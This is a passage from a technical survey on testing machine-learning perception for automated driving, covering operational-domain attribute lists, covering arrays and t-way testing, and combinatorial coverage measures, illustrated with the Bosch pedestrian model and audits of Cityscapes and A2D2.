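Testers can also begin with an accident or a defect and ask which conditions could cause it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives ODD attributes from hazards, causal chains and fault trees (diagrams that break an accident down into combinations of causes). It formally links each attribute to the events it influences, so a reviewer can see why the attribute is on the list. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) also uses trees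 to show how the factors that make perception uncertain arise from interactions between their sources.

Sahu and Carlan adapt to machine learning a method called defect-based testing, in which testers define classes of likely defects and then look for inputs that reveal them. A defect class might be a dataset that leaves out part of the ODD or a model that is vulnerable to noise. Testers choose a measure for one class, add data if the dataset falls short on that measure, and check whether the model scores worse on the new data. Then they repeat this with another measure.

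This was first tried on a model that marks railway tracks in images. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. Adding artificial fog to all the test images lowered the model's average overlap with the correct areas from 57.68% to 43.87%. In a second trial, a model that recognizes stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original images and 32.6% with artificial snow added. The labels didn't include snow either.

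A lower score is weak evidence that a new attribute belongs on the list, because almost any image becomes difficult if it is degraded enough. Random pixel noise reduced the railway model's score to under 5%, but that result matters only if a train's camera can produce such noise. A lower score in fog does matter, because trains run in fog.

### No proof of a complete list

Each method is complete only relative to its own starting point. The CV-HAZOP experts could check that they had considered all 884 combinations, but they had no similar way to check that their list of 52 parameters was complete. According to Zendel, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries by 2023. Ontologies built from the same source can also differ. Wotawa describes a braking model based on the Euro NCAP protocols that needs 34,634 tests to cover all triples, while the model of Klück and colleagues, based on the same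 protocols, needs 21,418.

In test 70 of Wotawa's simulations, the car avoided a crash on a dry road but crashed on a wet one. The cause may well have been braking distance rather than perception, but a partition without an attribute for road surface would put both runs in the same cell, and a tester who tried only the dry road would record a pass.

To prove a list complete, a tester would have to show that no unlisted property affects the model's output. For a neural network, the only evidence comes from test results. A failure that the listed attributes cannot explain suggests that something is missing, but the absence of such failures is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the missing property may hardly vary in the test images. For example, if every photograph was taken with a clean lens, the results cannot show whether lens dirt matters.

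Omitting an attribute can also widen the developer's claims. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) takes a permissive reading of the ODD as its basic assumption. Under that reading, a developer who never thought about lens dirt has approved the vehicle for any amount of it.

Testers usually add attributes to the list as failures occur. After a Tesla hit a truck in Taiwan in 2020, for example, Wotawa listed four influences on the crash: a bridge before the truck, a curved lane, the truck's white colour and a driver who did not react. The first three could become attributes in a perception test. Testers cannot tell from a single crash which of them mattered or whether they had to occur together, but they can vary each one separately in simulation.

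Wiesbrock also takes a uniform failure rate within each cell as the signal to stop refining an ontology. But testers can look for differences within a cell only by splitting it by properties they thought to record, so they could still miss an unknown attribute.

Since the list of attributes will still be incomplete at deployment, Sahu and Carlan add a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs at runtime. In their stop-sign trial, the monitor reduced the share of signs missed in artificial snow from 32.6% to 7.9%, counting only the images it accepted. The car must still respond safely when the monitor rejects an image of a stop sign.

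## How does t-way testing choose a small set of attribute combinations?

Even a modest list of attributes has more combinations of values than anyone could cover with images. T-way testing requires only that, for any t of the attributes, every valid combination of their values appears in at least one test. Pairwise testing is the case t = 2.

T-way testing saves work because one image contains many combinations. An image described by ten attributes contains 45 pairs of values, so a few well-chosen images can cover hundreds of pairs.

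### Five images for four attributes

Suppose a tester describes pedestrians by four attributes, each with two values written as 0 and 1. That gives 16 cells, and the tester picks five of them.

| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | day | dry | in the open | near |
| 0111 | day | rain | partly hidden | far |
| 1011 | night | dry | partly hidden | far |
| 1101 | night | rain | in the open | far |
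| 1110 | night | rain | partly hidden | near |

Four attributes form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 24 in all. The columns for light and distance, for example, contain day and near, day and far, night and far (twice), and night and near. The other five pairs of columns also contain all four of their combinations, so these five images cover all 24.

The table is a covering array of strength 2. A covering array of strength t has one row per test and one column per attribute, and any t columns together contain every valid combination of their values at least once.

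Four tests would not be enough. Each pair of columns would have to contain each of its four combinations exactly once, so every column would have two 0s and two 1s. We can swap 0 and 1 in any column that starts with 1, so that the first row is all 0s. Each column then has its other 0 in one of the three remaining rows. With four columns and only three rows, two columns must have that 0 in the same row. Those two columns are identical, so the combination 01 never appears in them.

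The five tests cover only 20 of the 32 possible triples, since there are four ways to choose three attributes and eight combinations of values for each choice. The missing 12 are those with a single 1, such as a distant pedestrian in the open in dry weather. A detector that missed only those pedestrians could pass all five tests.

Covering all 32 triples takes at least eight tests, because any three attributes have eight combinations. Eight are enough if the tester picks the cells with an even number of 1s, since any choice of three values then determines the fourth. These eight tests are half of all the cells, so t-way testing saves little when there are few attributes.

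### How many conditions a failure needs

Missing some triples matters only if some failures depend on three conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, investigated this by counting, in the records of ordinary software, how many conditions had to hold together for each failure to occur. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example of a failure that required two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

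The 2004 study analyzed 329 error reports from a large scientific data system NASA was developing, and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) lists the percentages together with those for network security software. Each figure below is the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

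| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

If no failure in a system depends on more than t conditions, testing all t-way combinations is in effect as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues call this "pseudoexhaustive" when the inputs are continuous and testers must first divide them into classes. They say nobody can know the right t in advance, and suggest choosing it from the failure history of similar systems.

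Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and some of the browser and server reports were ambiguous. Bug reports also describe only the failures people encountered, so a failure that needs seven conditions may not have happened yet. Pairs are sometimes not enough even for common faults. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise testing found over 80% of two types of flaw in the planner's output, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

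In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source software projects. They found that the share of value combinations a suite covered predicted how well it detected faults.

One possible explanation is that conditions in code usually involve few variables. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues count the variables in 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions from aircraft software. About 74% of the conditions involve one variable, and 98% involve at most three. A pedestrian detector has no such conditions, so separate evidence is needed to show whether its failures follow the same pattern.

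### How few tests are possible

The attributes with the most values set a lower limit on the number of tests. If one attribute has five values and another has four, they form 20 combinations. Each test can show only one of these, so pairwise testing needs at least 20 tests. For any t, the limit is the product of the t largest numbers of values:

N ≥ v_1 × v_2 × ... × v_t

Here v_1 is the largest number of values any attribute has, v_2 the next largest, and so on. A constraint that excludes some combinations of these attributes' values lowers the limit.

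Adding more attributes has a much smaller effect. For pairs of two-valued attributes, Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give an exact formula. The fewest tests for k attributes is the smallest N for which

C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) ≥ k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. With N = 5 this gives C(4, 3) = 4, so five tests are enough for four attributes. Six tests are enough for ten attributes, ten tests for 126, and 14 tests for 1,716.

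The proof also shows how to build the array. The first row is all 0s. In the remaining N − 1 rows, each column has a different arrangement of ⌈N/2⌉ 1s, with 0s elsewhere. Any two columns both have a 1 in at least one row, because each has 1s in more than half of these rows. Each column also has a 1 in some row where the other has a 0, because their arrangements differ but contain the same number of 1s. With N = 5, this gives the table of five pedestrian tests.

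The number of tests also grows slowly when attributes have more than two values, and a short argument with random tests shows why. Suppose there are k attributes with v values each. A random test misses a particular t-way combination with probability 1 − 1/v^t, so the expected number of combinations that N random tests all miss is

M = C(k, t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N

If every set of N tests missed at least one combination, the average number missed, M, would be at least 1. So if M is below 1, at least one set covers every combination. Each additional test multiplies M by the same fraction, while M grows only as a power of the number of attributes, k. The number of tests therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of k.

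For pairs of 20 attributes with three values each, M falls below 1 at 64 tests. For 40 such attributes, it falls below 1 at 76 tests, even though the number of cells increases from about 3.5 billion to 12 quintillion (1.2 × 10^19). Both test counts are upper limits on the size of the smallest array, and tools usually find much smaller arrays.

More generally, the number of tests is roughly proportional to v^t × log k, so adding attributes requires few extra tests, while adding values or raising t requires many. NIST, the US standards agency, advises testers to keep each attribute under about ten values, but has built test sets for more than 2,000 attributes. One more attribute with three values triples the number of cells but may not require any more tests. Extra cut points on the rain scale increase the number of tests more directly, especially if rain already has more values than most attributes.

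### How a tool builds the array

Two widely used programs are ACTS, which NIST distributes for free, and PICT, an open-source tool from Microsoft. SigmaZone, whose test software includes PICT, describes it as a greedy algorithm that builds the array one row at a time. A greedy algorithm makes the choice that looks best at each step and does not reconsider earlier choices.

For the four two-valued attributes, a strictly greedy algorithm produces six tests, although five would be enough. The first test, 0000, covers six pairs, and 1111 covers six new ones. Every remaining candidate adds at most four, so the algorithm might take 0011 and then 1100. That leaves four pairs, which need two more tests, 0101 and 1010. Breaking ties between equally good tests differently would still give six tests.

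Practical tools cannot compare trillions of candidates for every row, so they take further shortcuts and can produce noticeably more tests than necessary. Gladisch and colleagues got 13 tests from PICT for a model with 34 yes-or-no attributes, one for each label in the Cityscapes street images, while the exact formula gives a minimum of eight. But five extra images rarely matter, and for most larger problems nobody knows the true minimum. In 2011, for example, Lawrence and colleagues could say only that covering all triples of 13 two-valued attributes takes either 15 or 16 tests.

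ACTS uses an algorithm called IPOG. It starts with all combinations of values for the first t attributes, adds the next attribute by choosing a value for it in every existing row, and then adds new rows for any t-way combinations still missing. It repeats this until the table includes every attribute. ACTS can also use different strengths for different attributes. For instance, a tester could cover all triples of values for light, occlusion and contrast, but only pairs for everything else.

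When there are constraints, both programs must remove impossible combinations from their lists, or they would keep looking for tests that can't exist. Some combinations are impossible only because of several rules together. Suppose that under one rule rain always makes the street wet, and under another a wet street always shows reflections. Rain without reflections is then impossible, although neither rule alone excludes that pair.

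The tool treats any combination the constraints allow as possible and will include it in a test, so if a constraint is missing, the team may have to look for an image that makes no sense.

Czerwonka argues in *Pairwise Testing in Real World* that most pairwise tools lack the practical features that industry needs. PICT's seeding feature is useful for image datasets. The tester gives PICT a list of existing tests, and PICT adds only the tests needed to cover the remaining combinations.

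### The Bosch pedestrian model

Gladisch and his colleagues at Bosch applied PICT to their ten-attribute model of a child crossing at an intersection. Four of the attributes have 5, 4, 3 and 3 values, and the other six have 2 each, which gives 11,520 cells, or 9,216 after the constraint on reflections.

Without the constraint there would be 323 pairs of values. The constraint excludes two, wet without reflections and icy without reflections, which leaves 321. PICT covered all 321 with 21 tests. The model has five street conditions and four times of day, and pairing each condition with each time takes at least 20 tests, so PICT's set is at most one test larger than the minimum.

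The table shows how the numbers increase with t. The lower limits are the products of the largest numbers of values.

| t | Valid combinations | Lower limit on tests | Tests from PICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 60 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 180 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 360 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 720 | 1,224 |

PICT generated the six-way tests in two seconds and the pairs or triples in less than one, so computing time is no obstacle. Obtaining the images is harder. A team could stage or render 73 scenes for the triples without much trouble, but 1,224 would be a large project, particularly if each scene needs several images.

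The 21 pairwise tests use about 0.2% of the 9,216 cells. One of these tests must show rain on a dry street, because the model's only constraint does not exclude that pair. A photographer might find such a scene in the first seconds of a shower, or the team could add a constraint to exclude the pair and run PICT again.

### Would random images do as well?

A team could instead collect images without a plan and hope they include all the pairs. Gladisch and colleagues simulated this by drawing random tests from their model, running 100 trials for each sample size.

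Samples of 21 random tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average, so they covered roughly 91%. Samples of 50 missed about 3.2 pairs. Samples of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Random selection therefore covers most pairs with relatively few tests but needs many more to cover the last few.

The attributes with the most values cause much of this delay. A random test has a 1 in 20 chance of showing any particular combination of street condition and time of day, such as an icy street at night. The chance that N tests all miss it is 0.95^N, which is 34% for 21 tests, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. At 50 tests, the 20 combinations of these two attributes account for almost half of the expected misses.

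Random selection becomes less efficient relative to t-way selection as t increases. Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests can cover all three-way combinations of values for ten attributes with four values each, while random generation needs more than 900.

The Bosch experiment also makes unplanned collection look more effective than it would be in practice, because it draws every value equally often. On real roads, icy streets at night are much rarer than 1 image in 20. If they made up 1 in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 independent images for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Consecutive video frames aren't independent, so the team would have to record far more than 3,000 frames.

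### Existing tests and much larger models

Most teams already have some images when they begin. The Bosch team had eight existing scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. Using these as seeds, PICT reached full coverage by adding 15 tests, for a total of 23. A set built from scratch would have had only 21 tests, but the team would have had to create all of them, six more than with seeding. A team that collects photographs can also use a list of the missing pairs to decide what to photograph.

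The savings become much larger in the team's model of roads and lanes.

| Model | Attributes | Cells | Valid pairs | Tests from PICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 | 272,160 | 1,185 | 185 |
| Lanes | 8 | 6.8 million | 1,789 | 210 |
| Road and lanes | 15 | 1.8 trillion | 6,604 | 420 |
| With road friction | 16 | 7.4 trillion | 7,088 | 420 |

Combining every road test with every lane test would have produced 185 × 210 = 38,850 tests. PICT needed only 420 for the combined model, because a single test can cover pairs of road attributes, pairs of lane attributes and pairs that mix the two at once.

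These tests are road layouts for a simulator. They show that the method can handle a very large model, but the team did not run a detector on them, so they don't show how many perception failures 420 tests would find.

### What a complete array guarantees

A complete array includes every valid t-way combination of the listed values in at least one test, but this does not guarantee that the model answers any of the tests correctly. NIST calls combinatorial coverage a static property of the test set. Testers can therefore calculate it before running any tests, and it does not depend on the model's output.

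To judge the results, testers need the right answer for each test. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining it the oracle problem. For a pedestrian detector, the answer is usually a set of correct boxes drawn by an annotator or produced by the simulator. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses covering arrays to choose discrete settings for simulated drives, and states the correct behaviour separately as formal requirements. One requirement is that the perception system must correctly classify a road user within one second of it becoming visible to the laser scanner.

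A test can include a combination that normally causes a failure and still pass. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues includes a small program with a bug that appears only when inputs c and d are both 1. If a and b are also both 1, the program returns before it reaches the bug. A pairwise array must contain a test with c = d = 1, but that test passes if a and b are also 1. A three-way array always finds the bug because it must include a test with a = 0, c = 1 and d = 1.

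Something similar can happen in an image. Suppose the only test that combines fog with a cyclist also places the cyclist almost entirely behind a lorry. The pair counts as covered, but the lorry alone could cause a miss, so the test provides little evidence about how well the model detects cyclists in fog. Testers can prevent this by adding a constraint or by covering triples that include occlusion.

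Finding the cause of a failure is also harder than in software. Each test in the Bosch model contains 45 pairs, any of which might be responsible. If a program always behaves the same way, testers can rule out a pair that also appears in a passing test, provided nothing in that test masks its effect. A detector may find one cyclist in fog and miss another because of a detail that no attribute records, so one correct detection does not rule out the pair.

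An efficient array also has very little repetition. The 21 pairwise tests in the Bosch model cover 20 combinations of street condition and time of day, so 19 of those combinations appear in exactly one test. If the team used one image per test, it would probably have only one image for testing perception on icy streets at night.

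## How is the combinatorial coverage of an existing dataset measured?

Many teams collect thousands of labelled images before they consider using a covering array. They can still identify which combinations of attribute values those images contain from the labels alone. The measures below differ in what they compare the dataset with and in whether one image of a combination is enough to count it as covered.

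### Total coverage of four images

Total t-way coverage, which most authors simply call combinatorial coverage, is the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

where D_t is the set of t-way combinations that appear in dataset D, and U_t is the set of all valid ones. Each combination counts once, however many images contain it.

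*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) includes a small example with four tests of four two-valued variables. Replacing the variables with the pedestrian attributes from the five-image covering array turns the tests into these four images.

| Image | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | in the open | near |
| 2 | day | rain | partly hidden | near |
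| 3 | day | rain | partly hidden | far |
| 4 | night | dry | in the open | far |

The images contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, so pairwise coverage is 79%. These are the five missing pairs:

- night and rain
- night and partly hidden
- night and near
- dry and partly hidden
- rain and in the open

This list is more useful than the percentage because the team can use it to decide what to photograph. Two more images would fill all five gaps: a nearby pedestrian in the open on a rainy night, and a partly hidden pedestrian on a dry night. The last two gaps also show that pedestrians are partly hidden in every rainy image and in no dry one. This is a flaw in the dataset because, if a detector fails on images 2 and 3, the team cannot tell whether rain or occlusion caused the failures.

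Coverage falls as t rises, so a coverage figure means little without its value of t. The four images contain every individual attribute value (100%), but only 15 of the 32 triples (47%) and 4 of the 16 cells (25%). Kuhn and his co-authors report a similar decline for tests engineers wrote by hand for Bombardier Transportation. On average, those tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

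Even a low coverage percentage can also make a dataset seem more thorough than it is. If all attributes have two values and there are no constraints, each image contains one of the four possible combinations for every pair of attributes, so a single image gives 25% pairwise coverage.

Some tools report another figure, simple coverage. Simos, Kleine and colleagues define it in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* as the proportion of t-way sets of variables for which every valid combination of values appears. In the four images, only two of the six pairs of attributes are complete (weather with distance and pedestrian with distance), so simple coverage is 33%. If a report gives only the term "pairwise coverage", the figure for these images could be either 33% or 79%.

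Kuhn gives a larger example, a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The engineers had not designed the tests to cover combinations, but they included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs.

### Comparing two datasets

Total coverage compares a dataset with everything that is possible. A team may be more interested in whether its training images include the combinations in its test set, or those its cameras record after deployment. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) to compare datasets in this way:

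SDCC_t(B, A) = (number of t-way combinations in B but not in A) / (number of t-way combinations in B)

A value of 0 means that every combination in B also appears in A, and a value of 1 means that none does.

Suppose that the four images are the training set, and that the test set has two images. One shows a distant pedestrian in the open on a rainy night. The other has the same description as image 1. The two test images contain 12 different pairs, of which two (night and rain, rain and in the open) never occur in training. So

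SDCC(test, training) = 2/12 = 17%

In the other direction, the training set contains 19 pairs, and the test set lacks nine of them:

SDCC(training, test) = 9/19 = 47%

The 17% is the share of pairs in the test set that are new to the model, and the 47% is the share of pairs in the training set that the team never tests. Anyone who reports an SDCC value therefore has to say which dataset comes first.

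After deployment, the team can use recorded frames in place of the test set. SDCC(deployment, training) then shows how many of the combinations on the road were missing from training, and SDCC(deployment, test) shows how many the team has never tested. Lanus and her co-authors illustrate the measure with transfer learning, where developers apply a model trained on one dataset to another. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies the measure to labelled and unlabelled data to choose what to label next. It treats the model's input features as the attributes, which makes sense because a team can't compare unlabelled images by attributes that only an annotator could supply.

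SDCC has the practical advantage of not requiring a list of all the valid combinations, but it cannot reveal gaps that both datasets share. In the example, three pairs (night and partly hidden, night and near, dry and partly hidden) appear in neither the training set nor the test set, and neither SDCC value reflects their absence.

SDCC also counts combinations rather than images. Cody and his co-authors calculated it for handwritten digits, which they described by four attributes, including the digit itself and the average brightness of the image. When they rotated the digits by 90 degrees, only 9% of the pairs of attribute values in the rotated images were absent from the upright ones, but 3,152 of the 10,000 rotated images contained at least one of these new pairs. Conversely, 28% of the pairs in the upright images were absent from the rotated ones. Experiments, such as those in *Metric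 Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023), are needed to determine whether a high SDCC goes with more errors.

### Requiring more than one image

Total coverage and SDCC both count a combination as present after one image. Cheng and colleagues allow experts to ask for more. In their k-projection coverage, k plays the role of t, and each value of each attribute has a weight. The number of images that a combination needs is the product of the weights of its values. Coverage is then

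cov_k(D) = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

Both sums run over all valid k-way combinations c. The dataset has n(c) images of combination c and needs w(c). Because of the minimum, extra images of a common combination cannot make up for missing images of a rare one.

Take the four training images again, and give "partly hidden" a weight of 2 and every other value a weight of 1. Six of the 24 pairs involve a partly hidden pedestrian and now need two images each, which raises the total required from 24 to 30. The dataset has two images each for day and rain, one each for near and far, and none for night or dry weather, so these six pairs contribute 6 of the 12 images they need. The other 18 pairs need one image each, and 15 of them are present. Coverage is

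(6 + 15) / 30 = 70%

If every weight were 1, the formula would give 19/24 again, the same as total coverage.

Testers can multiply the weights of the attributes in a combination. If night had a weight of 3 and partly hidden had a weight of 2, their combination would need six images. Cheng and his co-authors also allow testers to add the weights, which would give five images, or take the larger one, which would give three.

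The formula counts data points, so ten consecutive frames of the same pedestrian count as ten. A team that wants ten different scenes has to count scenes or recordings instead of frames.

### The bound on dataset size

Covering every cell takes exponentially many images, but Cheng and his co-authors prove that full k-projection coverage needs only a polynomial number when k is fixed. If there are n attributes with at most v values each, and no weight is greater than β, the number of images needed is at most

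C(n, k) × v^k × β^k

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attributes, each choice has at most v^k combinations, and each combination needs at most β^k images. The product of these three numbers would be enough images even if each image counted toward only one combination.

Their example has 20 attributes with three values each and all weights equal to 1.

| What to cover | Calculation | Number |
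|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3^20 | 3,486,784,401 |
| Pairs | 190 × 3^2 | 1,710 |
| Triples | 1,140 × 3^3 | 30,780 |

The paper gives 10,260 for the triples, which is 1,140 × 9, apparently because the authors multiplied by the number of value pairs instead of value triples. The paper also sets the parameter α to 3, which would mean four values because it numbers them from 0, but its number of cells shows that the authors meant three. Neither error affects the argument, since the correct number of triples, 30,780, is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the number of cells.

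The bound is also far above what a team would need, because each image contains 190 pairs. The random-test argument for covering arrays showed that 64 tests are enough to cover all 1,710 pairs.

Large weights offset much of this saving. If every value has a weight of 10, each pair needs 100 images and each triple needs 1,000. Any two attributes have nine combinations, so a team would need at least 900 images to cover the pairs. It would need at least 27,000 to cover the triples.

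### How hard the calculation is

Counting the combinations in a dataset is easy. When there are constraints, the difficult part is the denominator.

To measure coverage of whole cells, the tester has to count the lists of values that satisfy all the constraints. Cheng and his co-authors show that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For k-way combinations with a fixed k, the tester only has to decide whether each combination appears in at least one valid cell. This problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Without constraints, the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

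Filling gaps in coverage with as few images as possible is easy for single values without constraints. Each new image gives every attribute a value that the dataset still lacks, and v × β images are always enough. For triples, it is NP-hard even to decide whether one more image could raise coverage by a given amount.

The proof turns a logical formula into a dataset. Each clause involves three variables and rules out one combination of true and false values, which becomes an existing data point. That point's other attributes take a filler value with a weight of 0. A new data point can add a new triple for every choice of three attributes only if it avoids all the existing combinations, which means that its values satisfy the whole formula. A fast method for finding the best new image would therefore also determine whether such a formula can be satisfied, a problem for which nobody knows a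 fast method.

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary models are often manageable. The paper's prototype uses an integer-programming solver to find the one data point that adds the most coverage, then repeats the search. It was tried on six attributes, such as the weather and the number of lanes, for a detector of cars ahead. One constraint rules out a car driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 69 valid pairs. Starting from five images, the prototype added six more to cover all the pairs.

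### Counting how often combinations occur

With all weights equal to 1, a pair that appears in one training image counts as much as a pair that appears in 5,000. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) therefore extended the coverage measures to include frequency. They call the method combination frequency differencing and argue that it suits machine learning because what a model learns depends on how common each attribute is in its training data.

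The comparison uses a threshold T. A combination x distinguishes dataset B from dataset A if

frequency of x in B > T × frequency of x in A

In the example, the combination of night and far appears in one of the four training images and one of the two test images, so it is twice as frequent in the test set. A threshold of 1.5 would flag it, although SDCC counts it as covered. For a more realistic case, suppose that rainy nights appear in ten of 10,000 training images (0.1%) and in 50 of 1,000 frames from deployment (5%). The combination is fifty times as common in deployment as in training, but it adds nothing to SDCC.

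With only six images, a difference in frequency could easily be due to chance. Kuhn and colleagues warn of the same problem in large datasets, because there can be more possible combinations than observations, so some will look distinctive by chance. A tester should therefore check the counts behind a high ratio before collecting more images.

The authors developed these comparisons for other purposes, such as finding combinations that appear in failing tests but not in passing ones. They demonstrated frequency differencing on hardware components called physical unclonable functions, not on images. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues) has since used it to study differences between training and validation data. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found in a pilot study that skew in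 a dataset could raise or lower a model's performance.

Frequency differencing examines one combination at a time, while measures such as KL divergence compare whole distributions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses these distribution-level measures to assess representativeness separately from completeness.

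### The Bosch audits of Cityscapes and A2D2

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch measured the pairwise coverage of two public driving datasets. They would have preferred to use scene descriptions, but the datasets had none that were detailed enough, so they used the segmentation maps, in which annotators had assigned every pixel to a class such as road, person or bus. Each class became a yes-or-no attribute, with the value "yes" if the class covered more than 50 pixels of the image.

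| Dataset | Images | Attributes | Possible pairs | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

These percentages show which kinds of object appear together, but give almost no information about weather, lighting or occlusion. A person who covers 60 pixels counts the same as one who fills half the frame. A quarter of the possible pairs are cases where neither class is present, which are easy to cover for most classes.

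Labelling conventions explain most of the gaps in the Cityscapes training set. Three labels have the same value in every image: "ego vehicle" (the car that carries the camera), "out of ROI" (the area outside the region of interest) and "license plate". The additional tests that PICT generated imply that the first two are always present and the third is always absent. The streets must have contained cars with license plates, so the label is missing because of how people annotated the images.

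A label that never changes creates many gaps. Paired with a label that does vary, it leaves two of the four combinations missing, and two constant labels together leave three missing. If the other 31 labels all vary, the number of gaps due to the three constant labels is

3 × 31 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 195

The training set lacks about 229 pairs in total, so these three labels account for roughly 85% of the missing pairs. Without these labels, coverage would be about 98%.

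PICT calculated that four more images would cover the pairs missing from the training set, but three of the four must not show the ego vehicle. To collect those three, a team would have to move the camera or crop the images, and it would learn very little about the detector. Someone has to review the missing pairs before the team decides which images to collect.

The validation set has a more serious gap, because none of its images contains a tunnel. A model could fail in every tunnel without affecting its validation score. Leaving out the same three labels raises validation coverage only to about 90%, assuming that "tunnel" is the only other constant label. The labelling conventions therefore do not explain the difference between the training and validation sets.

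In A2D2, every label appears at least once. Of the 703 pairs of labels, 602 have every combination and the other 101 lack one each. The labels with the most missing combinations are rain dirt, speed bumpers and the car's own body.

Without the three constant labels, the Cityscapes training set has higher coverage than A2D2 (98% against 96.4%), even though A2D2 has more than four times as many images. The two datasets also have different lists of classes, so we can't learn much from either comparison about the streets they show.

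### The same images with other attributes

The four pedestrian images show how much a coverage percentage depends on the attribute model. The images are the same in every row below, and only the attributes, values or constraints change.

| Change to the attribute model | Pairs present | Valid pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 24 | 79% |
| Split "far" into two ranges | 19 | 30 | 63% |
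| Remove weather | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| Remove distance | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Add lens (clean or dirty), with every image clean | 27 | 40 | 68% |
| Exclude rain at night | 19 | 23 | 83% |

Splitting "far" into 25 to 50 metres and over 50 metres adds six possible pairs, but the number of pairs in the dataset stays the same, so coverage falls from 79% to 63%. Merging the two ranges brings it back to 79%. But simplifying the model doesn't always raise coverage. Removing weather raises it because many of the pairs involving weather were missing, while removing distance lowers it because almost all of the pairs involving distance were present.

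Adding an attribute also lowers coverage in large models. The Bosch team's 420 road and lane tests covered every valid pair until the team added road friction to the model. The unchanged tests all had normal friction, so they cover only about 94.9% of the 7,088 pairs in the larger model.

Pairwise coverage also depends on how testers divide a property into attributes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, gives the example of tests that alter both the image and the text. Suppose each has five families of alteration at three levels of strength. If every alteration is one value, the image and the text each have 15 values, and pairwise coverage requires all 225 combinations. If family and level are separate attributes, there are only 94 pairs, and as few as 25 tests may cover them. Both test sets would have "100% pairwise coverage", but the smaller set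 would leave most combinations of a specific image alteration with a specific text alteration untested.

Testers also have to decide which combinations to count in the denominator. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. The missing combination is a coverage gap if testers accept that a vehicle may encounter snow in sunshine. If they instead assume that every relevant combination already appears somewhere in their data, the pooled data have 100% coverage by definition.

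Two coverage percentages are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same attributes, values, constraints and t, as the Cityscapes training and validation figures are. A team with a 95% coverage target could reach it by collecting the missing images, but also by merging "foggy" with "overcast" after seeing that it has hardly any fog. To prevent this, the team would have to settle on the attribute model before measuring coverage, and publish any later change with the new percentage.

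## How are attribute combinations matched to real and synthetic images?

Coverage percentages depend on the attribute values assigned to the images. Most datasets come with values for only a few attributes, so a team usually has to add the rest before it can measure coverage. If a combination is missing, the team then has to find or make an image with those values.

### Where the labels come from

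Human annotators are expensive and also make mistakes. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) looked at ten celebrity portraits that annotators had labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair but that the team's own classifiers had rejected. One portrait showed no glasses, and four showed no wavy hair.

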